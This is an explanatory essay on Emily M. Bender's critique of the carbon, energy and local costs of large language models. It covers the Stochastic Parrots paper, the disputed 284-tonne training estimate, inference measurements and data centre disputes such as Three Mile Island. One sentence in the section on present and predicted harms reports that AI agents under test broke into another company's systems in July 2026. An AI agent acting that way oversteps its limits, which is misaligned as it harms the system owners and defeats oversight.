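# Emily M. Bender on the environmental and financial costs of large language models

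## What the Stochastic Parrots paper said about cost

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of it. Bender argues that before building bigger models, researchers should weigh the carbon emissions and financial costs, and ask who bears them. The argument first appeared in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper deals with that problem and with biased training data,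 and the short third section covers cost.

Before she wrote about large language models, Bender worked in a part of computational linguistics that has little data. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Stanford doctorate in 2000 and two decades of work on grammars that a computer can use, including US government grants to generate such grammars automatically for endangered languages. She now directs her university's master's programme in computational linguistics, and according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emily M. Bender*, she was on *Time* magazine's first list of the most influential people in AI, in 2023.

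The paper was a reaction to how fast the models were growing. These rows come from its table of recent systems. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set during training.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2021 | Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

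From the first row to the last, the number of parameters grows about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold. Computing cost grew less than the number of parameters because Switch-C uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text.

Language models use energy in both training and inference. Training builds a model once, running many processors at once for days or months. Inference is each later use of the finished model to produce an output. Researchers usually convert the electricity used into carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which measures all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. The conversion depends on how the power is generated, so the same training run can have very different carbon footprints in different places.

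### How the paper came about

Bender was recommending other people's work on the subject a year before she wrote about it. She told the story on the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in an episode with two researchers who measure the models' environmental footprints (Bender and Hanna, 2023, *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*). At the Seattle climate march in September 2019, Bender saw a sign inviting people to ask about the carbon impact of AI, and she pushed through the crowd to tell the person holding it about a new paper by Emma Strubell. That person was Strubell, one of the two guests on the episode and now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

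Bender's collaboration with Gebru began on 8 September 2020, when Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, messaged her to ask whether she knew of any papers on the risks of large language models. Bender (2022) recounts in *When the media comes calling* that she knew of none and proposed that they write one. She sent an outline two days later, and they submitted the paper to a conference on 7 October. In November Google told the co-authors it employed to retract the paper or remove their names, and on 2 December Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Bender then gave the draft to MIT Technology Review (2020), which described its contents three months before the conference. She thought the dispute explained most of the attention the paper received. She told Tech Brew in *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) that anyone who read the paper would wonder why Google had fired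 someone over it.

### The figures and the requests

The section on cost first compares an average person's emissions, about 5 tonnes of CO2 a year, with the estimated 284 tonnes emitted in training one translation model, or 57 years' worth. The estimate comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). It includes a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs to find a good one. Google researchers later cut the estimate by a factor of 88. Strubell and colleagues put an ordinary training run of the same model, without the search, at 192 pounds of CO2e (about 87 kilograms), so the search raised their estimate more than 3,000-fold.

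Bender and colleagues also write that training BERT once takes about as much energy as a trans-American flight. Strubell's table compares emissions, not energy, and its figure for the flight is one passenger's share of a trip between New York and San Francisco, not the whole plane's emissions. The table gives 1,984 pounds of CO2e for the passenger and 1,438 for training the small version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

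"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks whether language models can be too big, but it gives no carbon figure for any of the largest models. GPT-3 and Switch-C appear in its table of model sizes but not in its discussion of emissions. The omission is understandable, because the paper was surveying published work and little had been published. Still, readers have to work out for themselves how BERT's emissions show that the next models will emit far too much.

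"Stochastic Parrots" reports that a gain of 0.1 on a standard score for translation quality had cost about $150,000 in computing, and notes that renewable electricity used by data centres is not available for anything else. Its advice to researchers draws on green AI, a proposal by Roy Schwartz and colleagues. The computing used for the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and the field gave researchers little credit for matching the best score with a tenth of the energy. When Schwartz's team sampled papers from three leading conferences, most offered better accuracy as their only main contribution, and none offered better efficiency.

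"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes that every paper report its energy use and emissions, so that readers can compare methods on these measures as well as accuracy, and greater efficiency becomes a result worth publishing. Free tools for measuring energy use already existed in 2021. The paper also repeats advice from the tools' developers to run experiments where the grid is cleaner and to consider the trade-off between energy and performance before deploying an energy-intensive model. Bender gave Tech Brew a simpler reason for reporting energy use. She said computer scientists find it easy to think of their work as abstract, even though training and running a model is "a physical process that takes physical electricity".

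Strubell and colleagues had measured the energy used to train models in a research setting. The Stochastic Parrots paper warns that once companies deploy models, inference might over time use far more energy than training did, and that warning has held up well. It can therefore make sense to use more energy in training to get a model that needs less to run. Suppose one model takes 100 megawatt-hours more to train than another but saves one watt-hour per use. It makes up the difference after 100 million uses. A research prototype will never be used that often, but a popular product might be within days, so which model uses less energy overall depends on how much people use it. The paper gives no estimate for inference, but it calls for studies comparing the cost of doing a particular job with a language model to the cost of doing it without one.

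### The Maldives and Sudan

After summarising other people's research, Bender and her co-authors begin their own argument by noting that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". They draw on the literature on environmental racism, which describes how pollution and climate damage fall most heavily on racially marginalised communities. They then ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan in 2020 to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models, when nobody is building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

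They leave it as a question. Written out as an argument, it seems to need four premises:

1. Training and running ever larger language models adds to climate change.
2. Climate change hurts marginalised communities first.
3. Those communities get little from the models.
4. It is unjust to make some people pay for what mainly benefits others.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* supports the third premise with more than the missing languages. It argues that most language technology serves people who are already well off. To get much out of Siri or Alexa, a person must be able to buy the device and speak a language variety it can handle. The paper adds that biased models do the most harm to marginalised groups, who are also the most likely to live with pollution, including in rich countries. It therefore says that rising costs "doubly" punish these communities. Bender told UW News in *Large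 computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that a cost-benefit analysis has to consider who gets the benefits and who bears the costs, because they are different people.

Without emissions there would be no complaint, however lopsided the benefits, and the emissions the paper reports are very small next to the harm it describes. BERT's two-thirds of a tonne would have no detectable effect on the level of the Indian Ocean. For Sudan, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a news report on the number of people affected by flooding, but does not estimate how much of the flooding was due to climate change. A critic can fairly say that the injustice, though real, is tiny, and that the same reasoning would condemn almost anything that people in rich countries do with electricity.

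Emissions can't be dismissed just because they are small, since climate change consists of contributions that are each too small to notice. The Stochastic Parrots paper also objected to a trend, and a trend that steep is easier to question early than late. But these points show only that language models' emissions deserve some concern. How much they deserve depends on the total from training and using the models, which the paper does not give. Bender said in 2023 that, whatever their exact size, the footprints were "big enough that we need to think about it". That is a good reason to measure them, but an argument to stop building larger models would need a figure for the emissions.

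A flight to the Maldives emits far more carbon than training BERT did, but many Maldivians make their living from the tourists on board. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) argues that an English-language model differs from other sources of carbon because it offers the same people nothing. The paper judges who benefits by which languages the models cover. This is a rough guide, because a better flood warning or a new drug developed with the help of an English-language model could reach people who never use one. Bender's slides from a September 2021 talk on the paper make a slightly softer claim, that such communities are "rarely" able to see the benefits.

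### Would a model in Dhivehi settle it?

The missing models are only part of the paper's complaint, and people have since built some of them. The open Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026) included Sudanese Arabic among the dialects used in fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared 14 speech recognition systems on Arabic dialects, and the best result for Sudanese was an error rate of about 15% of characters, against about 4% for the standard language. Dhivehi is further behind. Researchers still class it as a low-resource language for speech recognition, as in *From Sinhala to Dhivehi* (2026), and the review *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) includes a study with only about a million tokens (words or parts of words) of Dhivehi. The paper's example has therefore weakened more for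 Sudan than for the Maldives.

Extra models would mean extra emissions, though perhaps not many. *Doing More with Less* (2026), on Sudanese speech recognition, points out that adapting an existing large model takes much less data than building one. This partly supports and partly weakens Bender's argument. Speakers of Sudanese Arabic can benefit from a large model that was not made for them, but only because somebody has already built it and caused the environmental damage that involved.

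Access to a chatbot would poorly compensate someone whose house has flooded. The fourth premise combines the idea that people who enjoy a thing should bear its burdens with the idea that nobody should wreck other people's homes, whatever they give in return. A good Dhivehi model would go some way towards sharing the benefits fairly, but it would do nothing about the harm, and the Maldives example is persuasive mostly because of the harm. The injustice therefore depends both on the emissions, which determine how much damage there is to answer for, and on the spread of benefits, which determines whether the people who suffer that damage get anything back.

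A footnote in the Stochastic Parrots paper praises Masakhane, a project in which researchers develop machine translation for African languages with the participation of the people concerned, and notes that such work does not involve "amassing terabytes of data". The paper cites the lack of large models for languages such as Dhivehi as evidence of whom the technology serves, not as a request for a giant model in every language. Bender has kept to this position. In *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (September 2026), an episode of her podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the guest was Keoni Mahelona of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. The episode covered what goes wrong when large companies bring their own solutions to Indigenous languages, and how to start from the communities' expertise and goals instead. On that view, a Dhivehi model from a large American company might leave much of the complaint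 unresolved.

### Environmental cost first

"Stochastic Parrots" concludes that at this scale "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". "First" probably means first in time, because the later sections recommend that researchers consider financial and environmental costs "up front", before they choose a line of work, and then ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. "First" could also mean that environmental cost outweighs everything else, but the paper doesn't argue for that much stronger claim.

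Some readers complained that the paper was one-sided because it catalogued risks and left out most of the benefits. Bender told Tech Brew that plenty of other papers covered the benefits and this one set out to collect the risks. She added that a language model is not a specific application, so the risks and benefits have to be weighed for each use. That is reasonable for inference, where each use consumes its own energy and has its own purpose. It is harder to apply to training, because the developer uses the energy before anyone knows what the uses will be and cannot recover it if they disappoint. This is probably the best argument for considering energy use early, although "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not make it in these terms.

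On the podcast with Hanna, recorded on 30 October 2023, Bender said that people who cite the paper for the carbon footprint of AI should instead cite her guests, Strubell and Sasha Luccioni, who had done the measuring. She said *Stochastic Parrots* had only contributed by "reminding people to think about the environmental racism angle". That seems about right. Strubell and colleagues had already raised questions of fairness in 2019, but chiefly on behalf of academics who could not afford the computers. They also suggested that the energy might be better used to heat a family's home. *Stochastic Parrots* extended the question of fairness to the people of the Maldives and Sudan in 2021.

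## The 284-tonne estimate and the dispute over measurement

Strubell and colleagues arrived at 284 tonnes without access to Google's records. They needed four quantities: the power the hardware draws, how long it runs, the extra electricity a data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, and how much CO2e the grid produces per kilowatt-hour. They combined these in two formulas:

Energy in kWh = 1.58 × t × (c + m + g × p) ÷ 1,000

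CO2e in pounds = 0.954 × energy in kWh

Here t is the running time in hours, c and m are the watts the main processors and the memory draw, g is the number of graphics processors (GPUs), and p is the watts each GPU draws. The average data centre in 2018 used 58% more electricity than its computers did, which is why the formula uses 1.58. The 0.954 is the US grid average.

Strubell's team measured power by running models on their own machines for up to a day, and took running times from other researchers' papers. For the architecture search, the Google researchers who ran it had reported 979 million training steps. An ordinary run of the large translation model took 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight GPUs, so at that rate the search would take 274,120 hours. The eight GPUs and their host computer drew about 1,515 watts:

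1,515.43 × 274,120 × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 = 656,347 kWh

656,347 × 0.954 = 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes

Putting 84 hours into the same formula gives the 87 kilograms for an ordinary run. Only the hours differ, so the 284-tonne estimate depended on the assumption that each step of the search took as much computation as a step of full training.

The search actually ran on TPUs, Google's own chips. Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions figure for TPUs because Google had not published the chips' power consumption, but they did list a price of up to about $147,000. The $150,000 in the Stochastic Parrots paper matches that price, but the 284 tonnes beside it assumes GPUs, on which the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

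Strubell's team also estimated the emissions from developing one of their own models, a program for analysing sentences. They counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the project's logs. One training run of the finished program came to 39 pounds of CO2e, and the whole project came to 78,468 pounds, or about 36 tonnes. This would have been a sounder example for Bender and her co-authors than the 284-tonne estimate, because it used recorded running times.

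### Google's objection and its correction

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper before it came out. In an email to staff in December 2020, he wrote that it "ignored too much relevant research", as VentureBeat reported, and said it disregarded advances that made training more efficient. Google would not comment on Gebru's departure and referred reporters to this email, according to Fortune (2020). The published paper does discuss smaller versions of BERT and the green AI proposal, though it gives no figures for what better chips or data centres save. It could not have cited the most damaging evidence, which Google published in April 2021, a month after the conference.

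It appeared in a paper by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Dean was a co-author, and so were the researchers who had run the search. They reported that it used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, about as much as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. The factor of 88 breaks down like this, with rounding:

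| Correction | Divide by | Tonnes of CO2e left |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 |
| The search used a smaller version of the model | 2.3 | 122 |
| Each step processed an eighth as much text | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPUs did more work per watt than GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre had an overhead of 10%, not 58% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| The local grid was about as dirty as the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

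Strubell's team made a real mistake about the size of the task, and the two corrections for it multiply to 18.7. Google's team had searched with a stand-in that needed less computation than the full task, and scaled up only the best models. Patterson and colleagues admit that the original paper scattered these details over several subsections. The corrections for chips and overhead don't reflect the same kind of mistake, since Strubell's team had said that they were estimating for GPUs in an average data centre. A university that ran the search on such equipment would have emitted about 15 tonnes.

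Sasha Luccioni later suggested comparing energy instead of carbon, because critics of such estimates tend to point to Google's renewable power. Switching to energy would not correct the 284-tonne estimate, because the grid accounted for almost none of the error and the energy estimate was too high by the same factor of 88.

Strubell and colleagues greatly overestimated the emissions from the search, but they somewhat underestimated those from an ordinary training run. They had assumed that each GPU drew 189 watts when training the large translation model. Patterson's team at Google measured 296 watts, counting everything in the rack, which raises the run's estimated emissions in an average American data centre from 87 kilograms to about 136.

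Patterson and colleagues also reported emissions for some of the largest models, which the Stochastic Parrots paper lacked. Training GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited 284-tonne figure. Google's Switch Transformer has almost nine times as many parameters, but training it emitted only about 72 tonnes before counting Google's purchases of clean energy, because it uses a small part of its network at a time. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to carbon emissions, which complicates the Stochastic Parrots paper's question of whether language models can be too big.

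### Did the paper treat the figure as typical?

Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who blogs about data centres, argued in 2026 that this one error did much to convince people that AI was uniquely wasteful. Masley accuses the Stochastic Parrots paper of relying on Strubell's numbers and "treating them as the typical cost of training language models".

Bender and colleagues' wording is more careful than Masley's charge suggests. They wrote that Strubell's team had trained the model "with neural architecture search" and estimated 284 tonnes for that procedure. Their next sentence gives the much smaller figure for BERT and specifies that it excludes tuning. Google's researchers did not make Masley's charge. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) calls the estimate understandable and lists Bender's paper among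 those that repeated it. It cites two other papers for confusing the one-time search with ordinary training, which inflated the estimate of one model's emissions 120,000-fold.

Still, Masley has a point. Bender and her co-authors put the 284-tonne outlier first, set it beside one person's annual emissions and left out the 87-kilogram figure. They did not explain that the search involved trying 15,000 models, and they wrote that Strubell's team had "trained" a model when it had only estimated the search's emissions. A reader new to the field could easily conclude that training a translation model emits 284 tonnes. Bender's slides for a talk in September 2022 are harder to defend, because they give 284 tonnes for a "Transformer model training procedure on GPUs" without mentioning the search or the correction from 17 months earlier.

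Masley adds that the section's call to put energy first would have made little sense if the example had been a couple of researchers taking a flight. That seems too strong, because although the passage would look silly with 3.2 tonnes in place of 284, it would be stronger than the original with GPT-3's 552 tonnes. According to Masley, nobody has updated the paper with either figure.

Dean later asked Strubell in public to stop citing the old figure. Strubell replied that it was inappropriate for someone so senior to keep bringing up the error, and that doing so drew attention to an "old, irrelevant estimate" when newer ones existed for much larger models. Strubell is right that the estimate is irrelevant, but people keep citing it. Masley found the environmental site Earth.Org using it as late as November 2025.

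### The reply on the podcast

Strubell and Luccioni answered Google in the first part of their 2023 episode with Bender and Hanna. Strubell accepted that the estimate was wrong, but said that an error about one search could not show that the total was small. When Patterson's team had asked for her comments, she had told them to publish the actual numbers, and she now cites their paper for those.

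Bender disputed the prediction in the title of the 2022 paper. Patterson and colleagues had made it conditional on the whole field adopting efficient models, chips and data centres in places with clean power. They calculated that these choices together had cut the emissions from training a translation model of a given quality 747-fold in four years. They also found that machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in one sampled week each April from 2019 to 2021. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a steady share would mean that machine learning was using more energy.

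Strubell objected that greater efficiency can increase total use, because people do more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. She thought Google's researchers seemed unaware of it, but they had conceded the point in a footnote to the 2021 paper. They wrote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models, and that this was a better risk than staying inefficient.

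Luccioni complained that nobody can refute a claim about the future. Meta later estimated that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, emitted 8,930 tonnes based on the local grid, 16 times the figure for GPT-3. One model cannot establish the total for a whole field, and the prediction could still come true by 2030, but emissions do not appear to have plateaued so far.

The two sides were closer on disclosure than their tone suggests. Patterson's team wanted researchers to publish their energy use and emissions because outsiders get them wrong, and Luccioni said outsiders have to estimate because companies publish so little. She also saw harm in bad estimates, because once the public believes that a chatbot query uses half a litre of water, the company has no reason to release the real number. People had used Strubell's comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars to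 criticize researchers who were running small programs on a laptop, some of them for climate science.

Bender thought the costs were large enough to need attention whatever their exact size. But she accepted that, while it is reasonable to suspect OpenAI and Google of wasting energy, specific claims about them are "unfounded" because the companies have not released their data. This is a good rule, and stricter than the one the Stochastic Parrots paper followed.

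On the day of the recording, the White House issued an executive order that included a trial of the National AI Research Resource, which was to give researchers publicly funded computing. Bender wanted the resource to disclose where its energy came from, and its users to report how much energy their experiments used. She also raised the idea of disclosing where the chips were made. Such rules would cover academics but not the companies with the biggest models, though they would give outsiders real measurements to compare with their estimates.

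### Measurements since then

Luccioni and Strubell were already measuring models that anyone can download. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), written with Yacine Jernite, they compared 88 models and found that general-purpose generative models used far more energy than specialised ones for the same task. The Stochastic Parrots paper had called for this kind of comparison. Generating an image took about 60 times as much energy as generating text.

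In August 2025 Google published *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, with Patterson and Dean again among the authors. It reported that the median text prompt to Google's chatbot, Gemini, used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure covers the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case of a surge, and the data centre's overhead. Counting only the busy AI chips, as some earlier estimates did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google put the emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, after crediting itself with the clean energy it buys. On the podcast Luccioni had called such credits an accounting scheme that does not erase the original emissions. At the US grid average that Patterson's team used for GPT-3, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.10 grams.

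The figure leaves out training, and it is a median, so half of all prompts use more, some of them perhaps far more. One cause is reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *Energy Costs of Communicating with AI* (2025), Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher tested 14 downloadable models on 1,000 questions and found that some reasoning models emitted up to 50 times as much carbon dioxide as models that answered concisely. Agents are another cause. An agent fixing a program calls the model again after each step, so a single instruction can set off hundreds of calls.

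*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), by Jacob Morrison and colleagues, including Strubell, is a much better source on development emissions than the 284-tonne estimate. It reports that creating a family of open language models emitted 493 tonnes of CO2e in total. Development, including failed and experimental runs, added about half as much again to the emissions of the final training. In Strubell's 2019 project, the ratio of development to final training was about 2,000 to one. Developers can run thousands of trials of a small program but not of a model that takes weeks to train, so the old multipliers should not be applied to large models.

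Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford returned to the rebound effect in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), arguing that technical efficiency alone cannot guarantee a smaller footprint. Total energy is energy per use multiplied by the number of uses. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so use would have to grow 33-fold to cancel the saving. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the text Google's models processed each month grew about 50-fold over roughly the same year.

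The total appears to have risen, but the two numbers aren't closely comparable, because one describes a typical prompt to one app and the other counts tokens across all of Google's products. Some of the growth would have happened without the efficiency savings, as Google added AI answers to its search engine and more people took up chatbots. Nobody knows how much, so the growth doesn't prove a rebound. The case against assuming that efficiency will solve the problem is much stronger than the case that efficiency has made it worse.

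### Comparisons with people and with Netflix

Comparing AI with a human writer can also make its footprint look small. On the 2023 podcast, Bender and her guests discussed a paper by Bill Tomlinson and colleagues, who calculated that an AI system emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a human in writing a page of text. They based the human figure on a share of a person's whole annual footprint. Bender replied that the comparison makes no sense because "people exist" and will go on existing. Her objection invalidates the headline number, since a writer who hands a page to a chatbot still eats and heats the house. But the same chart also showed higher emissions for the laptop the writer would have used than for the chatbot, so the chatbot does save emissions if the writer turns the laptop off sooner.

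In August 2026, Bender objected to a Forbes article headlined "AI Is Almost Green Compared To Netflix, Zoom, YouTube". According to the article's figures, which Bender and Hanna (2026) read out in *Working 9 to Hype*, an hour of high-definition video takes 0.12 kilowatt-hours and produces 42 grams of CO2, a short email produces 4.7 grams, and an AI image produces one gram. The article noted that the emissions from one email are tiny but those from billions a day are not. Bender pointed out that it did not make the same point about AI images.

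She is right that small units have to be multiplied by volume. The test is to do it for both sides. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day. It has not published a detailed measurement like Google's, so suppose that each prompt uses Gemini's 0.24 watt-hours:

2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh = 600 MWh a day, or about 0.22 TWh a year

At that rate ChatGPT would use as much electricity in just over two days as it took to train GPT-3, so the Stochastic Parrots paper was right to warn about inference. Yet a year of this use is only about 0.05% of the 415 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimates all data centres used in 2024. Netflix reported 95 billion hours of viewing in the first half of 2025. At the article's 0.12 kilowatt-hours per hour, a year of viewing at that pace would use about 23 terawatt-hours, roughly 100 times the total for the prompts.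 Much of the electricity for streaming probably goes to televisions and home routers, which the figure for prompts excludes, but streaming would still use more even if its figure is several times too high. Multiplying by volume therefore supports the article on text prompts.

The weakest number in the sum is 0.24, which is the median for another company's chatbot. Calculating a total requires the average, and a small share of very long reasoning tasks could raise that far above the median. If every prompt used 50 times as much, the total would be 11 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.6% of the electricity that data centres used. The sum also leaves out images and video, agents and other software that call OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, every other company's models, and all training. A company could replace most of this guesswork by publishing the share of its electricity that goes to AI, as Patterson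 and colleagues did for Google from 2019 to 2021.

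## Data centres and the people who live near them

In 2021 Bender wrote about the emissions from training one model and the people in the Maldives and Sudan who might be harmed by them. Since 2024 she has talked much more about data centres and the people who live near them. Her focus changed because companies that had trained a few large models now had to run them for hundreds of millions of people, and were building very large data centres to do it.

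In October 2024 she and Hanna discussed data centres on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Paris Marx, a technology journalist who had just made a podcast series about them. They started with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had told a conference that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather "bet on AI solving the problem" than hold AI back. Bender replied that we already have the problem. As a linguist, she also objected to a news report that AI was "demanding" more energy, because the word attributed to machines a decision made by people at technology companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, annoyed her in the same way. In 2020 Microsoft had promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and called this its moonshot. When Smith said that the moon was now five times further away, Bender responded, "No, actually you made some decisions."

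Schmidt's argument is weak even for someone who expects a lot from AI. Climate damage increases with every tonne emitted, so missing a target is no reason to stop limiting emissions. AI may well help to design better batteries and reactors, but countries would still have to agree to build them and to close the power plants they replace. Bender wanted people to get on with "the political work of addressing the climate crisis".

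Reading from Microsoft's sustainability report, Hanna said the company's emissions had risen 29.1% since 2020. Emissions from its own operations and the electricity it bought had fallen by 6.3%. The rise came from indirect emissions, which had grown by 30.9% and made up 96% of the total. They include emissions from making the building materials and chips that go into data centres. Hanna blamed the AI gold rush, but AI can explain only part of the increase. The figures end in mid-2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft had been building data centres for its ordinary cloud business throughout.

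The 6.3% fall may also overstate Microsoft's progress. Marx explained that companies subtract renewable power they have paid for, even if it was generated in another region or at another time of day. He cited a Guardian estimate that emissions from the data centres of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were 662% higher than the companies reported. Bender gave Microsoft some credit for publishing so much data, but wanted an independent auditor to work out what it added up to.

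Microsoft had also promised to replenish more water than its data centres consume, partly by paying for projects elsewhere. Bender said it was nice if the company helped some other community, "but that doesn't help the people who are living around the data center". This was a strong point, because water saved in one river basin doesn't help a town in another. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so removing a tonne in Iceland can make up for emitting one in Virginia. Local harm is also easier to prove, since a water company can meter what a data centre takes, while nobody can trace a flood in Sudan to one language model.

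### Present harms and predicted ones

In a chapter of *The AI Con* (2025) titled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", Bender and Hanna argue that people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who expect it to solve everything all overrate the technology and distract from the damage it already does. Voices of VR, a podcast that covered the book, listed harm to the environment, workers and human rights among the damage that Bender and Hanna have documented. Bender made the same contrast in mid-2026 on The Hot Dish, a podcast about rural America. The host Heidi Heitkamp, a former senator from North Dakota, asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was coming. Bender said absolutely not, and that the danger "has to do with the actions of people".

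The contrast is a useful reminder that a town with a falling water table can't wait for a debate about superintelligence to finish. It is less convincing as an argument against the larger fears. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Bender and Hanna covered the break-in in an episode about exaggerated rumours of a singularity. People can reasonably worry about what the programs do as well as the money and resources they use, and the neighbours' complaint is just as valid if both worries are sound.

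### Three Mile Island

Two consecutive episodes of Bender and Hanna's podcast in March 2026 were about data centres. The first, *Data Centers in Space!?* (2026), discussed plans to put them in orbit. The second, *Data Centers Go Nuclear* (2026), was about Pennsylvania and featured Maia Woluchem and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society, who had been interviewing people across the state.

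Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, had two reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, in the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. Unit 1 ran until 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. In September 2024 the energy company Constellation announced that it would restart Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and that Microsoft would buy the power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centres use in the region. The reactor's output is about 835 megawatts. At that rate, it would take about an hour and a half to generate the electricity used to train GPT-3.

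Bender found it astonishing that Constellation praised Unit 1's safety record as if it weren't at the same plant as the reactor that melted down. The new name looks like an attempt to make people forget, and Garofalo remembered seeing the old sign under a plastic cover. But Unit 1 is a separate reactor that ran for decades without such an accident, so Constellation can be right about its record.

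Constellation said the restart would create 3,400 direct and indirect jobs, add $16 billion to the state's economy and bring in more than $3 billion in state and federal taxes. The numbers came from a study by the consultancy Brattle Group for the state's council of building unions, whose members would get some of the work. Woluchem thought such projections were hard to check, because people often count short-term construction jobs at data centres that later need only a few staff. That criticism is fair for data centres but applies less well to a nuclear plant, which needs operators, engineers and guards for as long as it runs.

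Constellation also promised $1 million in charitable giving to the area over five years. Bender called this "basically buying off the community" and took it as a sign that the company knew it might not be welcome. Woluchem said the money might pay for a small park. The sum is about a three-thousandth of the promised taxes, which is small for an attempt to buy off a community. The people Woluchem had met were divided for other reasons. Some remembered illness in their families after the accident, while others, like the owner of a struggling diner, hoped for a busier town.

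Garofalo had seen something similar in Berwick, where Amazon was planning a data centre and offered money to restore an old community theatre. Bender guessed that somebody at Amazon has the job of finding out what each town would like, though she said she didn't know. Such gifts depend on the company's goodwill. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed making developers sign a legally binding community benefit agreement or lose federal tax incentives, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). His bill would also limit companies' ability to sue towns that turn them down.

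### Clean power for whom?

The Stochastic Parrots paper pointed out that renewable electricity used by data centres isn't available for anything else. The usual reply is that technology companies pay for clean power that would not otherwise exist, and Three Mile Island is a good example. Bender answered that people who say this talk "as if we couldn't work for that goal without tech investing". She also complained that they take the need for the data centres for granted, and only then ask whether nuclear power is better than coal or gas.

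The disagreement is about what to compare the project with. Running 90% of the time, the reactor would generate about 6.6 terawatt-hours a year. Suppose that a data centre uses the same amount, and that gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour make up any shortfall on the grid:

| What happens | Change in yearly emissions |
|---|---|
| A data centre opens and buys the output of a clean plant that was already running | +2.6 million tonnes |
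| A data centre opens and pays for a clean plant that would otherwise stay shut | none |
| The clean plant opens and the data centre does not | −2.6 million tonnes |

In the first case, the company can report that it runs on clean power while everyone else burns more gas. Microsoft's deal is an example of the second case, which is much better. Bender is asking about the third. She is right that it would be best for the climate, but somebody would have to pay for it, and Unit 1 had been shut for exactly five years when Microsoft signed. The US government later backed a $1 billion loan for the restart, as the AI Now Institute notes in its policy proposals on data centres. So public money was available, but only for a plant that already had a customer for 20 years, and the companies have the stronger argument here.

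Restarted reactors will not meet the whole industry's demand. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double the 2025 total, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. AI's share of the increase is nearly 60 times what Unit 1 would generate, and there are very few idle reactors to restart. Woluchem said the alternatives in Pennsylvania are coal and fracked gas.

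### Water, air and electricity bills

Bender told The Hot Dish that companies put data centres where energy and water are "under regulated", rather than where they are abundant. If one county objects, she said, the developer can go to the next, although the two may share a water table. Her Pennsylvania guests gave a more mixed account. Garofalo listed the state's history of deregulation among its attractions, but also its mild climate and its surplus of electricity.

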